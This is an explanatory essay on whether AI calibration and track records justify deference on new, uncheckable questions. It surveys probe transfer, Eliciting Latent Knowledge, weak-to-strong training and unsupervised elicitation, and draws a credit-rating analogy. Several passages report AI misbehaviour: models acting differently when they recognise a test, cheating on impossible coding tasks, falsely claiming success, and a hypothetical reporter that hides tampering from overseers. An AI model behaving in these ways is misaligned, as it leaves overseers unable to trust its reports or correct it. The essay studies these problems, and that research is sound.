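
Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, also found transfer from mathematics to factual questions. They trained a small separate network to predict from the main model's activations whether an answer was right, and its lead over other methods was larger on the factual questions than on mathematics. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that another method kept its calibration advantage when models trained on mathematics were tested on computer code, and vice versa. But a method can outperform others and still have a high calibration error.

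### When probes fail to transfer

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* reports less encouraging results. The researchers trained probes to predict, before a model answered, how often it would get a question right in 100 attempts. The table shows Brier scores measured against that success rate for gpt-oss-20b, with the model's accuracy on each test in brackets. MATH, GSM8K and AIME are mathematics tests, and AIME is the hardest.

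| Probe trained on | TriviaQA (65%) | SimpleQA (4%) | GSM8K (96%) | MATH (96%) | AIME (69%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| SimpleQA | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| MATH | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| None (random confidence) | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

The MATH probe did very well on MATH and GSM8K but terribly on SimpleQA. Its SimpleQA score of 0.80 is about what it would have received for predicting a 93% chance of success on every question, when the model's accuracy was 4%. The SimpleQA probe made the opposite mistake and predicted failure on easy mathematics problems. Both probes seem to have carried over the typical success rate from their training questions.

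Probes usually transferred better within a subject than across subjects, but the MATH probe did slightly worse than random confidence on AIME. This is a bad sign for methods that train on easy tasks and are then used on hard ones. The TriviaQA probe did well on the two easier mathematics tests, but this result depended on the model. For Qwen3-8B, a TriviaQA probe scored 0.24 on GSM8K, only somewhat better than random confidence at 0.31. Training on a mixture of trivia and mathematics helped on related tests but not reliably on general exams.

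The advantage of a confidence training method can disappear even when the model moves from one set of factual questions to another. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) found that training confidence on correctness labels worked better than other methods on trivia questions, but not when the questions changed to biomedicine.

### Can these results be reconciled?

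Part of the explanation is probably that the studies measured confidence at different times. Yax and colleagues and the probe study measured it before the model answered, while the table of *CALIBER* results uses confidence stated after reasoning. Before reasoning, the larger CALIBER model's confidence on SimpleQA averaged 88%, both on questions it later got right and on those it got wrong. This looks much like the failure of the MATH probe. After reasoning, its confidence averaged 53% on right answers and 44% on wrong ones. The smaller model's confidence before reasoning was much lower, so models don't always start out this confident. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) found that confidence was generally better calibrated after answering in other models too, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the largest improvement in mathematics.

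The mix of successes and failures in the training data may also affect transfer. A probe trained on problems that a model nearly always solves gets few examples of failure. *CALIBER* kept only problems that an older model solved at most 70% of the time, and Ni and colleagues included errors from early in the main model's training. Neither result shows how much this choice alone affects transfer.

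It is also unclear how far each test was from the training data. TriviaQA and SimpleQA both consist of short factual questions, so they seem about equally far from mathematics by subject. Yet the calibration error of both CALIBER models was about 3.6 times as large on SimpleQA as on TriviaQA. The obvious difference is that the models answered most TriviaQA questions correctly but almost no SimpleQA questions. A distance measure based on similarity of meaning may miss this difference, but applying the same measure to all these studies would still be a useful start.

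Finally, consistency tracking alone might produce much of the observed transfer. It works well when a model's wrong answers vary. One test on SimpleQA took 20 sampled answers per question from gpt-oss-20b and used the share that matched the most common answer as the confidence. This gave a Brier score of 0.05, compared with 0.80 for the MATH probe. But *On Calibration of Large Language Models* points out that taking more samples can't fix the confidence when the most common answer is wrong.

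A direct test would use questions far from a reasoning model's training data and compare right and wrong answers that the model gives equally often across repeated attempts. If its confidence were lower for the wrong answers, the model would have learned something besides consistency that transfers to unfamiliar questions. The published averages can't show this. On TriviaQA, the larger CALIBER model's stated confidence averaged 80% on right answers and 53% on wrong ones, but the whole difference could come from wrong answers that vary between attempts.

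## Can calibration be tested on tasks that people cannot check?

Comparing a model's right and wrong answers requires somebody who can tell them apart. Nobody can do this reliably on superhuman tasks, so researchers have to train and test models on questions people can check and hope the results carry over. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains why even a perfect record on checkable questions may not be enough.

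"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what a camera will show for each possible sequence of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would look just as good. The AI must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations to predict the footage correctly. The problem is how to get the AI to report it when people ask whether the diamond is still there.

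An obvious approach is to add a component that answers questions, which Christiano and colleagues call a reporter, and train it on cases simple enough that people can easily see any tampering and be sure of the answer. But this training could produce either of two reporters. A "direct translator" converts the AI's own information about the diamond into an answer. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that as its answer.

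### Two reporters with the same record

Suppose each reporter states the probability that the diamond is safe, with these made-up results.

| Kind of case | Cases | Diamond safe | Translator states | Simulator states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple plan, no sign of tampering | 800 | 760 | 95% | 95% |
| Simple plan, obvious tampering | 200 | 10 | 5% | 5% |
| Complicated plan, hidden tampering | 100 | 5 | 5% | 95% |

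Both reporters are perfectly calibrated on the first 1,000 cases, which people can check, and have the same Brier score of 0.048. On the last 100 cases, the translator is still calibrated, but the simulator is overconfident by 90 points and its Brier score is 0.86.

Checking more of the simple cases would not help the overseer tell the two reporters apart. Both always state the same probability there, so each result leaves the odds between them unchanged. The overseer faces the same problem as the learner in Ben-David and colleagues' example with odd and even points, where two opposite possibilities fit all the old answers.

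Asking people to score the hidden cases would be worse than leaving them out. If the footage showed a diamond in 95 of the last 100 cases and people marked those 95 as safe, the simulator would look perfectly calibrated and the translator's estimates would look 90 points too low. Training on those labels would favor the simulator. Christiano and colleagues note that ordinary labeling mistakes have the same effect, because the simulator reproduces them and fits the training data better.

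They find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy cases would become a translator, since the AI already has the information and translating it seems the most natural way to answer. But they want a training method that works even in the worst case, and they could not rule out the simulator there. A follow-up post, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, describes the problem as unsolved in the worst case and adds that such cases may or may not come up in practice. A real system could also mix the two, giving its own estimate on some subjects and the usual human opinion on others.

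### Does training on easy tasks carry over?

Early experiments on transfer from easy tasks to hard ones were encouraging. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) gave one model ten sample questions with answers and tested it on college science and mathematics. Its accuracy was between 52.8% and 55.3% whether the samples came from third grade, eighth grade, high school or college. Across several datasets and training methods, easy examples usually provided 70% to 100% of the improvement that hard examples did. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has. They found that performance may begin to decline when the gap in difficulty is large enough.

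In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues studied a different problem, in which the supervisor makes mistakes. To simulate people supervising a superhuman AI, they trained GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model, roughly at the level of GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between the weak model's accuracy and its own accuracy when trained on correct labels. The share rose to nearly 80% when the training also rewarded GPT-4 for being confident in its own answers, even where they contradicted the labels. But when the task was to predict which chatbot responses people prefer, models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

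Both studies measured accuracy, so they provide little evidence about calibration. The method that did best in the second study could make calibration worse, because it rewards confidence whether or not the answer is right. Burns and colleagues also warn that a strong model may learn to imitate its supervisor's errors.

### Three harder tests

Some methods would not need correct answers to the hard questions, but Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual test questions make these methods look better than they are. In most tests, truth is the most noticeable difference between the answers, right and wrong answers are about equally common, and the model could answer every question. Real tasks beyond human ability may have none of these features. For each feature, the researchers built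 datasets that lacked it and tested the methods on them.

| Method | How it scores a claim |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | Asks the model whether the claim is true |
| Bootstrapped prompting | Does the same, but first shows the model examples labeled with its own earlier answers |
| CCS probe | Finds a pattern in the activations that gives "yes" and "no" versions of a claim confident, opposite scores |
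| PCA probe | Uses the pattern that varies most between the "yes" and "no" versions |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Learns from labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger |
| Combined probe | Trains on the CCS objective and the labeled easy statements together |
| Ensembles | Combine 128 or 256 probes, weighted by agreement or by success on the easy statements |

The first dataset had distracting features. In one test, the prompt gave the model a right and a wrong solution to a school mathematics problem and mentioned that a professor had given one of the two answers. The answer credited to the professor was picked at random, but mentioning it lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation and unusual verb tenses did much less harm. In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct. Every method except the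 PCA ensembles produced scores that matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. The professor result is a small-scale version of the human simulator problem, because the answers partly followed what somebody believed.

The task in the second dataset was to separate safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. Either 99% or all of the unlabeled training examples were safe, as they might well be in practice. Only the easy-to-hard probe had an AUROC above 0.75, reaching 0.87 with the larger of two models but 0.67 with the smaller one. Imbalance did not always lower performance. When all the training examples in the mathematics test were wrong solutions, the CCS and PCA probes did about as well as with a balanced set, or better.

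The third dataset is the most relevant to calibration. It mixed mathematics solutions with political value claims, such as a claim that the law should treat gun ownership as a fundamental liberty. A good method would give very high scores to right solutions, very low scores to wrong ones and middling scores to the value claims, which are neither right nor wrong. Canavan and colleagues measured this with

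relative confidence = ½Var(G) ÷ [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μG − μP)²]

where G stands for the scores on mathematics, P for the scores on political claims, Var for the variance and μ for the average. The measure is close to 1 if the mathematics scores are widely spread and all the political scores are in the middle of that range. It is 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution.

Every method scored below 0.6, including some that separated right from wrong mathematics solutions well (AUROC above 0.8). If the two averages are equal, a value below 0.6 means that the political scores were at least 82% as spread out as the mathematics scores. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that the methods were often at least as confident on the political claims as on mathematics. Bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all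 the politically liberal claims as correct. The CCS probe failed by learning to tell mathematics from politics, so its low relative confidence isn't evidence of strong confidence in political claims.

A probe did well when it was trained with correct answers to the mathematics problems and a target of 0.5 for every political claim. The model's activations therefore contained enough information to treat the two kinds of claim differently, but no method without those labels used it reliably. Combining methods or using ensembles helped only sometimes.

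These results are limited evidence about current systems. The models were versions of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, and they judged each claim without reasoning first. The scores were not stated probabilities. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing school mathematics with political opinions is unrealistic, and they did not test methods that fine-tune the whole model. Value claims may also have no right answer, whereas a superhuman task usually has one that people can't identify.

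### Why might nobody notice?

An overseer who tested bootstrapped prompting only on school mathematics would have found that its scores separated right answers from wrong ones well. They could not have learned from that result that the method gave high confidence to political claims. The researchers noticed this only because they knew which claims were political and had decided beforehand what the scores should look like.

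Canavan and colleagues call this kind of failure silent. People most need these methods on tasks where they have no correct answers, so they can't measure how well the methods work there. One possible use is detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. If the detector were confident but wrong, there might be no sign of the error until serious harm had occurred. The researchers therefore recommend testing methods on data with the same difficulties as the intended use. This should catch known problems, but they warn that real tasks could have others that nobody thought to include.

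### Models that recognize a test

Test results are also a reliable guide to ordinary use only if a model behaves the same way in both. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in the two settings. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but a correct description of the test's purpose raised its success rate substantially, and an incorrect one lowered it substantially.

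This behavior is common in recent models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found internal evidence that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behavior. More generally, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

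None of this evidence concerns stated confidence. But a model that could tell which of its answers people would check might be calibrated only on those, so awareness of tests makes any calibration record weaker evidence about the answers people can't check. More realistic tests should help. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, for example, bases its tests on real conversations with an earlier model.

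### When the answer is itself a probability

AI companies may soon rely on AI confidence to decide whether the next AI is safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents does much of the safety research on the next. This research leads to an overall safety assessment, which is a calibrated probability that the next AI is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If the probability is high enough, developers deploy that AI, and it helps to assess its successor.

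Developers could not check the calibration of such assessments in the usual way. Each generation provides only one case, and they can't safely test a possibly dangerous AI by giving it the chance to do serious harm. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and probes, and judge how much it reveals about the AI's behavior in more dangerous situations. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people are systematically bad at such judgments. In most sciences, later results correct these errors, but here the correction could come after a disastrous deployment.

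Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it, and describe two ways in which the assessment could still be badly wrong. The first is errors in individual research results, which they expect to be harder to spot than those in human research. AI mistakes may look unlike human ones. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Some arguments may also be too difficult for people to follow.

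Training on human approval makes the problem worse, because it removes mainly the errors that reviewers notice. Suppose 20 of every 100 papers contain a serious error and reviewers catch 15 of them. They accept the other 85 papers, of which 5 (6%) are flawed. Now suppose training leaves the number of flawed papers at 20 but makes the errors subtler, so that reviewers catch only 5. They accept the other 95 papers, of which 15 (16%) are flawed. Reviewers would see detected errors fall from 15% of papers to 5% and could easily conclude that the research had improved.

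Current models make errors when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Many such errors are fairly easy to catch. The prediction that AI research will contain more undetected errors than human research is based on how models are trained, and nobody has yet tested it.

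### Ten papers that share an assumption

The assessment could also be wrong even if every paper is sound, because the papers may share a weakness. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next AI isn't scheming. Taken as independent evidence, they make scheming look very unlikely. But if they all rely on the same theory of why models behave as they do, and that theory is wrong, they could all be misleading.

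Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that the chance of scheming is 20% before any research. A safe AI always passes a paper's test. A scheming AI passes half the time if the paper's main assumption is right, and always if it is wrong. Each assumption has a 10% chance of being wrong, so a scheming AI has a 55% chance of passing any one test (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1). The chance that it passes all ten is

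- with separate assumptions: 0.55¹⁰ = 0.25%
- with one shared assumption: 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1 = 10.1%

Combining these figures with the initial 20% gives the remaining chance of scheming after every test comes out well.

| Favorable papers | Chance of scheming, separate assumptions | Chance of scheming, one shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 2.5% |
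| 20 | 0.0002% | 2.4% |

With ten papers, wrongly treating the assumptions as separate understates the risk of scheming by a factor of about 39. More papers of the same kind could never bring the true risk below 2.4%. Testing the shared assumption would be far more useful. If testing reduced the chance that the assumption is wrong from 10% to 1%, the risk of scheming after ten papers would be about 0.3%.

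The outcome would do little to show which assessment was better. If the AI turned out to be safe, that would favor the 0.06% estimate over the 2.5% estimate by a factor of only 1.02.

In this example, anyone who knows about the shared assumption can do the sum correctly. Real connections are harder to find. AI agents may share weights and training data, human reviewers may share biases, and studies may share methods, much as the three AI weather models shared errors from their common training data. Bowkis and colleagues add that a group of papers can be connected even if no two of them are. They suggest borrowing techniques from forecasting and safety engineering, including diagrams that map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. Relying on a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but someone would have to trust the agent that chose them. Methods that break a question into parts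 for people to judge, such as debates between AIs, don't yet have a satisfactory way to recombine correlated probabilities.

The argument is a reason not to treat a large volume of AI research as strong evidence merely because the results agree. It isn't always a reason to prefer an all-human assessment, because teams of human researchers also share assumptions.

### Practice tasks with known answers

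Bowkis and colleagues propose studying these problems on tasks that are hard for the overseer to judge but have known answers. For example, laypeople could oversee the AI's work on questions that experts can judge but laypeople can't, and experts could then check how well the laypeople did.

In the diamond example, this would be like bringing in a security expert who can uncover some of the hidden tampering. A few well-chosen cases could then be very informative. Each time the expert found the diamond missing, the translator would have given that outcome a 95% chance and the simulator only 5%. One such case favors the translator by 19 to 1 and two favor it by 361 to 1, whereas 1,000 simple cases could not separate the two reporters.

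But such tests would rule out only a reporter that simulates laypeople. A reporter that simulates the expert would pass, and would go wrong only where the expert is also fooled. Better experts would be fooled less often, but on a superhuman task they would always be fooled in some cases.

Testers could also use research finished after the model's training data end, so that the answer exists but the model hasn't seen it. If an experiment settled the question, the answer doesn't depend on anybody's judgment, and the test can expose a model that merely repeats expert opinion. Most 19th-century physicists accepted the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves, until an 1887 experiment and the theory of special relativity led them to abandon it. A model that simulated those physicists, trained only on earlier texts, would have been confident that the aether existed. Testers would need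 to include unsurprising results as well as surprising ones, to avoid the forecaster's dilemma.

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest testing whether AI agents combine correlated evidence well by having them forecast sets of related events. Suppose researchers found 1,000 past cases with the same structure as the ten-paper example. An AI that ignored the shared assumption would predict fewer than one failure among them, when it should predict about 25. This would be a real calibration test, with enough outcomes to detect a large error. Researchers would still have to assume that an AI that combines correlated evidence well in past cases also does so in safety research, where some evidence may be correlated in new ways.

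The supply of finished research is limited because each new model is usually trained on more recent data. Bowkis and colleagues propose running some experiments on weaker models with earlier training data. This provides more test questions, but the results then have to carry over to stronger models.

There is already some evidence that models can do better than the experts who write the answers. On the physics problems that Chandra and colleagues rechecked, GPT-6 Astra did not reproduce the mistakes in the experts' solutions. However, this evidence is about the model's answers, not its confidence, and the experts could recognize their errors once they looked again.

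## Does a good record on familiar questions justify deference on new ones?

Deference means adopting or acting on another's judgment instead of one's own. People defer to doctors, navigation apps and weather forecasts, usually because these have been right before. An AI with an excellent record on questions people can check seems to deserve the same deference on those questions. Whether it also deserves deference on a new kind of question depends on what a person must believe about the AI to defer to it, and on whether the record supports that belief.

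### What does deferring to an expert require?

An obvious rule is to copy the expert. If a trusted forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, anyone who learns this should also give it 70%. Philosophers call this the Reflection principle. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, express it roughly as follows, for every claim q:

π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q)

Here π stands for the user's probabilities, P for the expert's probabilities, whatever they are, and ρ for one set of probabilities the expert might have. Supposing the expert's probabilities are ρ, the user adopts ρ.

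This rule fails for experts who doubt their own expertise. Suppose a user knows that either Bob or Carol is the real expert on some subject, but not which. Bob gives an 80% chance that he is the expert and a 20% chance that Carol is. If the user supposes that Bob is the expert, Reflection requires the user to adopt all of Bob's probabilities, including the 80% for "Bob is the expert". But on that supposition, this probability has to be 100%, so no user can follow the rule. Yet Bob's self-doubt seems sensible and is hardly a reason to ignore him. An AI that was unsure whether its own probabilities were the ones to follow would cause the same problem.

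Under a popular repair of the deference rule, the user adopts the probabilities the expert would have after learning that he was the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this is too weak. Suppose a machine part is either sound or cracked, and the user gives each a 50% chance. The supposed expert gives an 80% chance to "cracked" whenever the part is sound, and to "sound" whenever it is cracked. The user satisfies the repaired rule, because anyone who learned the expert's probabilities could work out the truth. But the expert would always lose when betting on the part, so letting him decide would be absurd.

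Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to an expert means preferring, for any decision, to let the expert's probabilities settle it. The goals remain the user's own. They prove that this is equivalent to a principle they call Total Trust:

E(X | expert's estimate of X ≥ t) ≥ t, for every quantity X and every threshold t

E is the user's own estimate. If the user learns that the expert expects at least 10 mm of rain, the user should expect at least 10 mm too. The user's estimate has to be on the same side of the threshold as the expert's, but the two don't have to match. For a yes-or-no claim, X is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if false, so the estimates are probabilities.

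Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own by every reasonable measure. A measure counts as reasonable if people always expect their own estimate to score better than any other fixed estimate, as they do with the Brier score. Suppose the user gives two hypotheses 50% each, while the expert gives the first 90% if it is true and the second 80% if it is true. The expert can't be sure of its own probabilities, because they depend on which hypothesis is true, so Reflection rules out deference. But the expert's Brier score will be 0.01 or 0.04, compared with 0.25 for the user (lower is better), and Total Trust allows the user to defer.

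Trusting an expert on every yes-or-no question does not justify trusting the expert with every decision. In an example that Dorst and colleagues found by computer, a user gives three possibilities probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%, and trusts the expert on every yes-or-no claim about them. An investment would gain 29 in the first case, lose 3 in the second and lose 13 in the third. The expert would recommend it under any of the sets of probabilities the expert might have, but by the user's own probabilities it loses 0.26 on average. Most calibration tests of language models only score answers as right or wrong, so even a very good result would not show that a model's probabilities are suitable for decisions with several possible outcomes.

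These equivalences describe what a user who defers must expect. They don't tell the user whether an AI really is more accurate.

### Trust about some questions but not others

Most deference is limited to certain subjects. Dorst and colleagues observe that people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. Total Trust can likewise be limited to quantities that depend on a chosen question. The equivalence with expected accuracy still holds for each quantity separately, and *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) extends it to measures of accuracy over all quantities at once.

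*Local Trust*, an online explanation of these ideas, gives the example of Alice, who forecasts rain. A user expects her forecasts to turn out as follows.

| Alice's forecast | Share of days | Rain on those days |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

Without a forecast, the user would give rain a 40% chance, for an expected Brier score of 0.24. Alice is slightly overconfident when she says 75%, but her expected score is 0.146, so the user should let her decide any bet on rain, whatever the stakes. The user can do slightly better by hearing the forecast first and reading 75% as 70%, but this only lowers the score to 0.145, so Alice's calibration matters much less here than her accuracy relative to the user's.

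But this tolerance for overconfidence has a limit, and Alice is exactly at it. A forecaster can be far more accurate than the user on average and still be the wrong one to decide a particular bet. Suppose it rained on only 65% of the days when Alice forecast 75%. Her Brier score would still be much better than the user's (0.154 against 0.236). But if a 73-cent ticket paid a dollar when it rained, Alice would buy it whenever her forecast was 75% or 100%. It would rain on 71% of those days, so she would lose about 2 cents per ticket on average, while a user who never bought one would lose nothing.

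None of this makes Alice trustworthy on other subjects. *Local Trust* points out that if the US National Weather Service started forecasting the price of Nvidia shares ten years ahead, people should probably ignore those forecasts. In the diamond example, a user could totally trust either reporter about simple plans, but only one of them deserves trust about complicated ones. To defer to an AI in a novel situation, a user needs a reason to expect it to be more accurate there, and the usual reason is its record.

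### Should an authority's judgment replace one's own reasons?

The best-known argument for deferring on the basis of a record comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who was writing about political authority. Zagzebski (2014) applies it to belief in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*. She argues that if I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working it out myself, the authority's belief should replace my other reasons rather than just being added to them. Philosophers call this preemption. The authority need not be a person, and Zagzebski mentions GPS systems as an example.

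Deferring to a more accurate AI only some of the time can lead to more errors than always deferring to it. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions and a user on 70, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 34 questions, and the AI will be right on 27 of those. A user who always follows the AI gets 90 right, while one who overrules it on a random half of the disagreements gets 80 right.

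In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, Keren accepts preemption but thinks this argument for it leaves out a difference between belief and action. As Zagzebski reports his objection, an investor must either sell a share or keep it, but someone deciding what to believe can also suspend judgment. If a false belief is five times as bad as a true one is good, the user in the example should suspend judgment on the 34 disagreements, because 27 true beliefs don't make up for seven false ones. Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgment too, and that the user will still do best by following it. With an AI, this reply works only if the AI can tell when it doesn't know, which is the ability most in doubt in a novel situation.

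In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann gives a different argument for preemption. An expert has normally considered all of a layperson's evidence and weighed it better. A layperson who adds the same evidence to the expert's verdict counts it twice and will probably end up further from the truth. Grundmann concludes that laypeople can't reject a claim just because it seems absurd. He imagines a rope tied tightly around the equator and then lengthened by 12 meters. Most people guess that the gap between the rope and the ground would be close to zero, but it would be about 1.9 meters all the way around. A correct answer from an AI at the frontier of research could seem just as absurd, so a user who trusted the AI only when its answers seemed plausible would reject some of the most valuable ones.

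Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks preemption is especially risky with AI. An AI's success can make it look infallible, its reasoning may be hidden, and users may assume that it has already taken their own evidence into account. Lange proposes a "total evidence" view, in which users weigh an AI's output together with their other reasons. They should defer by default to an AI with a well-established advantage, but withhold or reconsider deference if

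- the claim lies outside the AI's validated domain;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees; or
- the user has independent evidence that the AI plausibly did not consider.

The last condition can improve on always following the AI. Suppose that in four of the 34 disagreements, the user has seen a test result that the AI has not, and is right in three of them. Overruling the AI only in those four cases raises the number of right answers from 90 to 92. The user must be able to identify such cases, since overruling the AI at random would lower the number of right answers.

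In practice, the two views differ less than they seem to. Grundmann also allows laypeople to use evidence that the expert hasn't considered, and says that preemption no longer applies when experts judge matters outside their area. So defenders of preemption and defenders of total evidence can agree that a good record in one field doesn't automatically give an AI authority in another. They disagree mainly about how to treat its answers within the field where it has a good record.

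Lange's first condition is the most relevant to novel situations, but it is hard to apply. It is unclear whether an AI validated on medical questions counts as validated on a rare disease in children, so the reference class problem returns. Someone who withholds deference can still give the AI's answer some weight, but the total evidence view leaves the amount unspecified. Lange expects that few current systems will easily meet the requirements for default deference. His closest examples are narrow, such as medical imaging systems that have gone through rigorous clinical validation.

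### Can a forecaster be calibrated without knowing anything?

The first argument against relying on a record is that a forecaster can be calibrated in the long run without knowing any meteorology. Foster and Vohra proved this in 1998 in *Asymptotic Calibration*, which treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who controls the weather. If the forecaster may not randomize, the opponent can win. For example, an opponent who can predict the forecasts could choose rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and a dry day otherwise. But a forecaster who randomizes can be calibrated in the long run, whatever weather the opponent chooses.

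One way to do this uses only past forecasts and outcomes. Suppose it has rained on 35% of the days with a 30% forecast and on 35% of the days with a 40% forecast. The forecaster picks one of these two figures at random for today. If it rains, the record for 40% improves if that figure was picked, and the record for 30% worsens if that one was. If it stays dry, the reverse happens. With the right odds of picking each figure, these changes tend to cancel. Unless some figure already matches its record closely, there is a neighboring pair like this, with too much rain for the lower figure and too little for the higher one, because the share of rainy days can't be below 0% or above 100%.

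Foster and Hart (2023) remark that this result casts some doubt on whether calibration is the right test of expertise. The result and Dawid's example of a forecaster who gives the same chance of rain every day both show that calibrated forecasts need not be useful. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to judge an AI by calibration alone, but it is a much weaker objection to a record that also shows accurate forecasts and good ranking ability.

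A greater worry for novel situations is that the method stays calibrated by correcting its forecasts after each outcome. Without new outcomes, the corrections would stop and nothing would keep later forecasts calibrated. Language models don't work this way, but developers do use past outcomes to adjust a model's probabilities. A record that depends on such an adjustment is evidence about the next case only if the adjustment is still right for that case.

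A record of accurate predictions supports a prediction about a new case only if whatever made the earlier ones accurate also applies to the new case. In the cyclone experiment, a model trained without strong storms was about as accurate as the other models in ordinary tests, but what it had learned about weaker storms did not work for the strongest ones.

### What happened when credit ratings covered a new product?

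Credit ratings show what can happen when people rely on an old record to judge something new. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's grade debts by how likely the borrower is to repay. They had graded corporate bonds for most of the 20th century, and investors had a long record of defaults for each grade. The agencies later used the same grades for mortgage-backed securities, which pay investors out of many people's home loans, and for collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which often repackaged such securities.

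CDOs defaulted far more often than corporate bonds with the same rating. By Moody's own figures, the five-year default rate for corporate bonds rated Baa, its lowest investment grade, was about 2.2% from 1983 to 2005. For CDOs rated Baa, the five-year rate from 1993 to 2005 was about 24%, roughly 11 times as high. These figures predate the financial crisis, so there was already evidence that the corporate record did not apply to CDOs.

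Mortgage securities did even worse once house prices fell. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. A downgrade isn't a default, and many of these securities eventually repaid some or all of the money, but a top rating is supposed to mean that even a downgrade is unlikely.

The agencies' methods for the new products depended on assumptions that the corporate record had never tested, especially about how many homeowners would default at the same time. Data from years of rising house prices provided little information about a nationwide fall. The Commission also found that Moody's had no model designed for the combined risks of subprime mortgages until late 2006, after it had rated nearly 19,000 subprime securities.

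US rules had made deference to the ratings hard to avoid. From 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission let brokers hold less capital against bonds that recognized agencies rated highly. Later rules also used ratings to limit what money-market funds could buy and to set how much capital banks needed. An investor who distrusted a rating could ignore it, but institutions benefited under the rules from holding highly rated securities whether or not the rating was sound. In 2010 the Dodd–Frank Act required federal agencies to remove this reliance on ratings from their rules. A rule that accepted an AI's stated confidence without specifying which questions the AI's record covered could similarly lead many institutions to make the same mistake at once.

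The analogy is imperfect. Agencies describe ratings as opinions about relative risk, and a letter grade isn't a stated probability. The companies that issued the securities also paid for the ratings, so bad incentives may explain some of the failure. The ratings are famous because they failed, and a fair comparison would include less memorable cases where an old method worked well on a new product. Still, the example shows that a long and genuine record can badly mislead people about a new kind of case, even when experts use the same scale for both, though it doesn't show how often this happens.

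### How good is the alternative?

One argument for deference is that somebody has to make the judgment, and the alternative to the AI is usually a person, who also lacks a calibration record in novel situations. No diplomat has a record of forecasting first wars between nuclear powers, and no mathematician has a record on conjectures that nobody has solved. Superforecasters had an excellent record on politics and economics, yet their forecasts of AI progress were badly off. A user who rejects an AI because it is untested and then follows an equally untested person holds the AI to a higher standard.

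The AI also has to keep only some of its lead to remain more accurate than human experts. Suppose it is right on 90% of familiar questions in a field and the experts on 70%. A new kind of question will probably be harder for both, but the experts will do better only if the AI's accuracy falls by over 20 points more than theirs. An AI with a wide lead across many kinds of questions should therefore have an advantage on a new kind, unless there is reason to expect novelty to reduce its accuracy much more than people's.

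A good record on familiar questions sometimes doesn't carry over to new ones. On record-breaking weather, the older AI models lost their usual advantage over the physics-based model, whose equations still apply when a record is broken. But on the unpublished physics problems, the AI kept its lead, and GPT-6 Astra avoided mistakes that the experts had made in their own solutions. These examples suggest asking what each judge relies on and whether that will still work in the new case.

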